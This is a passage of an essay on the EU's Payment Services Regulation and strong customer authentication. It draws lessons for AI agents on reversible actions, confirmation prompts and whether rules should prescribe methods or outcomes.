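AI agents can make some actions reversible, which is mostly not possible with payments. A bank often cannot recover an instant transfer, but an agent's software can move deleted files to a bin for 30 days, save emails as drafts or copy a database before changing it. The user then has time to notice the effect of a mistake, which is often easier than predicting it from a confirmation prompt.

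If confirmation stops a share d of harmful actions and users notice and undo a share r of the rest, the remaining harm is:

remaining harm = (1 − d)(1 − r)

Suppose users would undo 60% of harmful actions. Without confirmation, 40% of the harm remains. A confirmation prompt that stops 14% of harmful actions lowers this to about 34%, so most of the reduction comes from users undoing actions. The agent must not be able to empty the recycle bin itself. Some actions also cannot really be undone, since a user cannot take back customer data, for example, once a stranger has copied it.

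### The new regulation's progress

The European Commission presented the PSR to a Council working party in July 2023 (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament adopted its first position on 23 April 2024 (Council of the EU, *Payment services in the internal market and amending Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010*, 2024). The member states did not approve theirs until 18 June 2025 (Agence Europe, *More than a year after European Parliament, EU Council adopts position*).

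The two sides reached a provisional deal that November. Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) refers to an "early second reading agreement", in which the Council adopts the agreed text first and Parliament then accepts it unchanged.

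Sources disagree on when the Council did so. Berryman cites the Council's voting results for 29 October, while The Portugal Brief gives 5 November. The vote probably took place on 29 October. Berryman explains that Parliament's tracker records the Council's position only after MEPs are told it has arrived, so 5 November may be the date of another step. The committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament's calendar lists the final vote for 14 December.

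If Parliament agrees and the EU publishes the regulation in January 2027, most of it will apply from autumn 2028 and the wider name check from spring 2029. The EBA has a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new technical standards on SCA. Companies could then have at most nine months before the main rules apply, half the notice they had in 2018. They already have working SCA systems this time, but any major change could cause another delay.

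### Whether to prescribe the method or the result

SCA mostly prescribes a method, because a bank must check two factors however low its fraud rate is. The exemption for transaction risk analysis is a partial exception because it depends on the provider's fraud rate.

The PSR moves slightly towards rules based on results. It would let a bank use two biometric factors, such as a face and a fingerprint, if the bank could show its regulator that they were fully independent and secure. The EBA would also have to keep its standards neutral between technologies and business models.

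Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants to go further and replace detailed authentication rules with rules based on outcomes, which would give banks more choice over how to prevent fraud. It started with contactless payments. Since March 2026, banks have been able to set their own limits for low-risk contactless payments instead of following a fixed £100 limit. UK Finance's latest annual fraud figures end in 2025, so they do not show whether the change was safe.

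When a rule prescribes a method, companies know what to build, and a supervisor can quickly check whether a bank asks for two factors. In 2019 the authorities also lacked the data to set a sensible fraud target for every kind of payment. But a bank could follow the method while scammers persuaded its customers to approve payments. Britain's refund rule came closer to regulating the result, because banks had to refund victims and could choose how to prevent scams. The firms with the worst records then improved the most.

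A target for fraud alone would also be a mistake, since a bank could meet it by refusing many genuine payments or by serving only customers who are easy to authenticate. Article 88 of the PSR text guards against the second problem by requiring banks to offer a free method that suits customers with disabilities or few digital skills. Under the same article, banks generally cannot make SCA depend on owning a smartphone.

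For AI agents, the choice between limiting errors and prescribing a method should depend on how soon and how reliably a regulator can measure harm. Shoppers usually notice a wrong purchase within days, so a law could set a maximum error rate and let operators decide when to ask for approval. A faulty database migration may be rare and disastrous and go unnoticed for months, so it makes more sense to prescribe a method, such as a backup and a trial run on a copy.

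A law that prescribes approval prompts should let a company replace them if tests with planted requests show that another safeguard stops more harmful actions without wrongly blocking more good ones. The law should also leave the test thresholds to a regulator that can update them every few months. By contrast, the PSR text does not require the Commission to report on how well the fraud rules work until seven years after the regulation enters into force.
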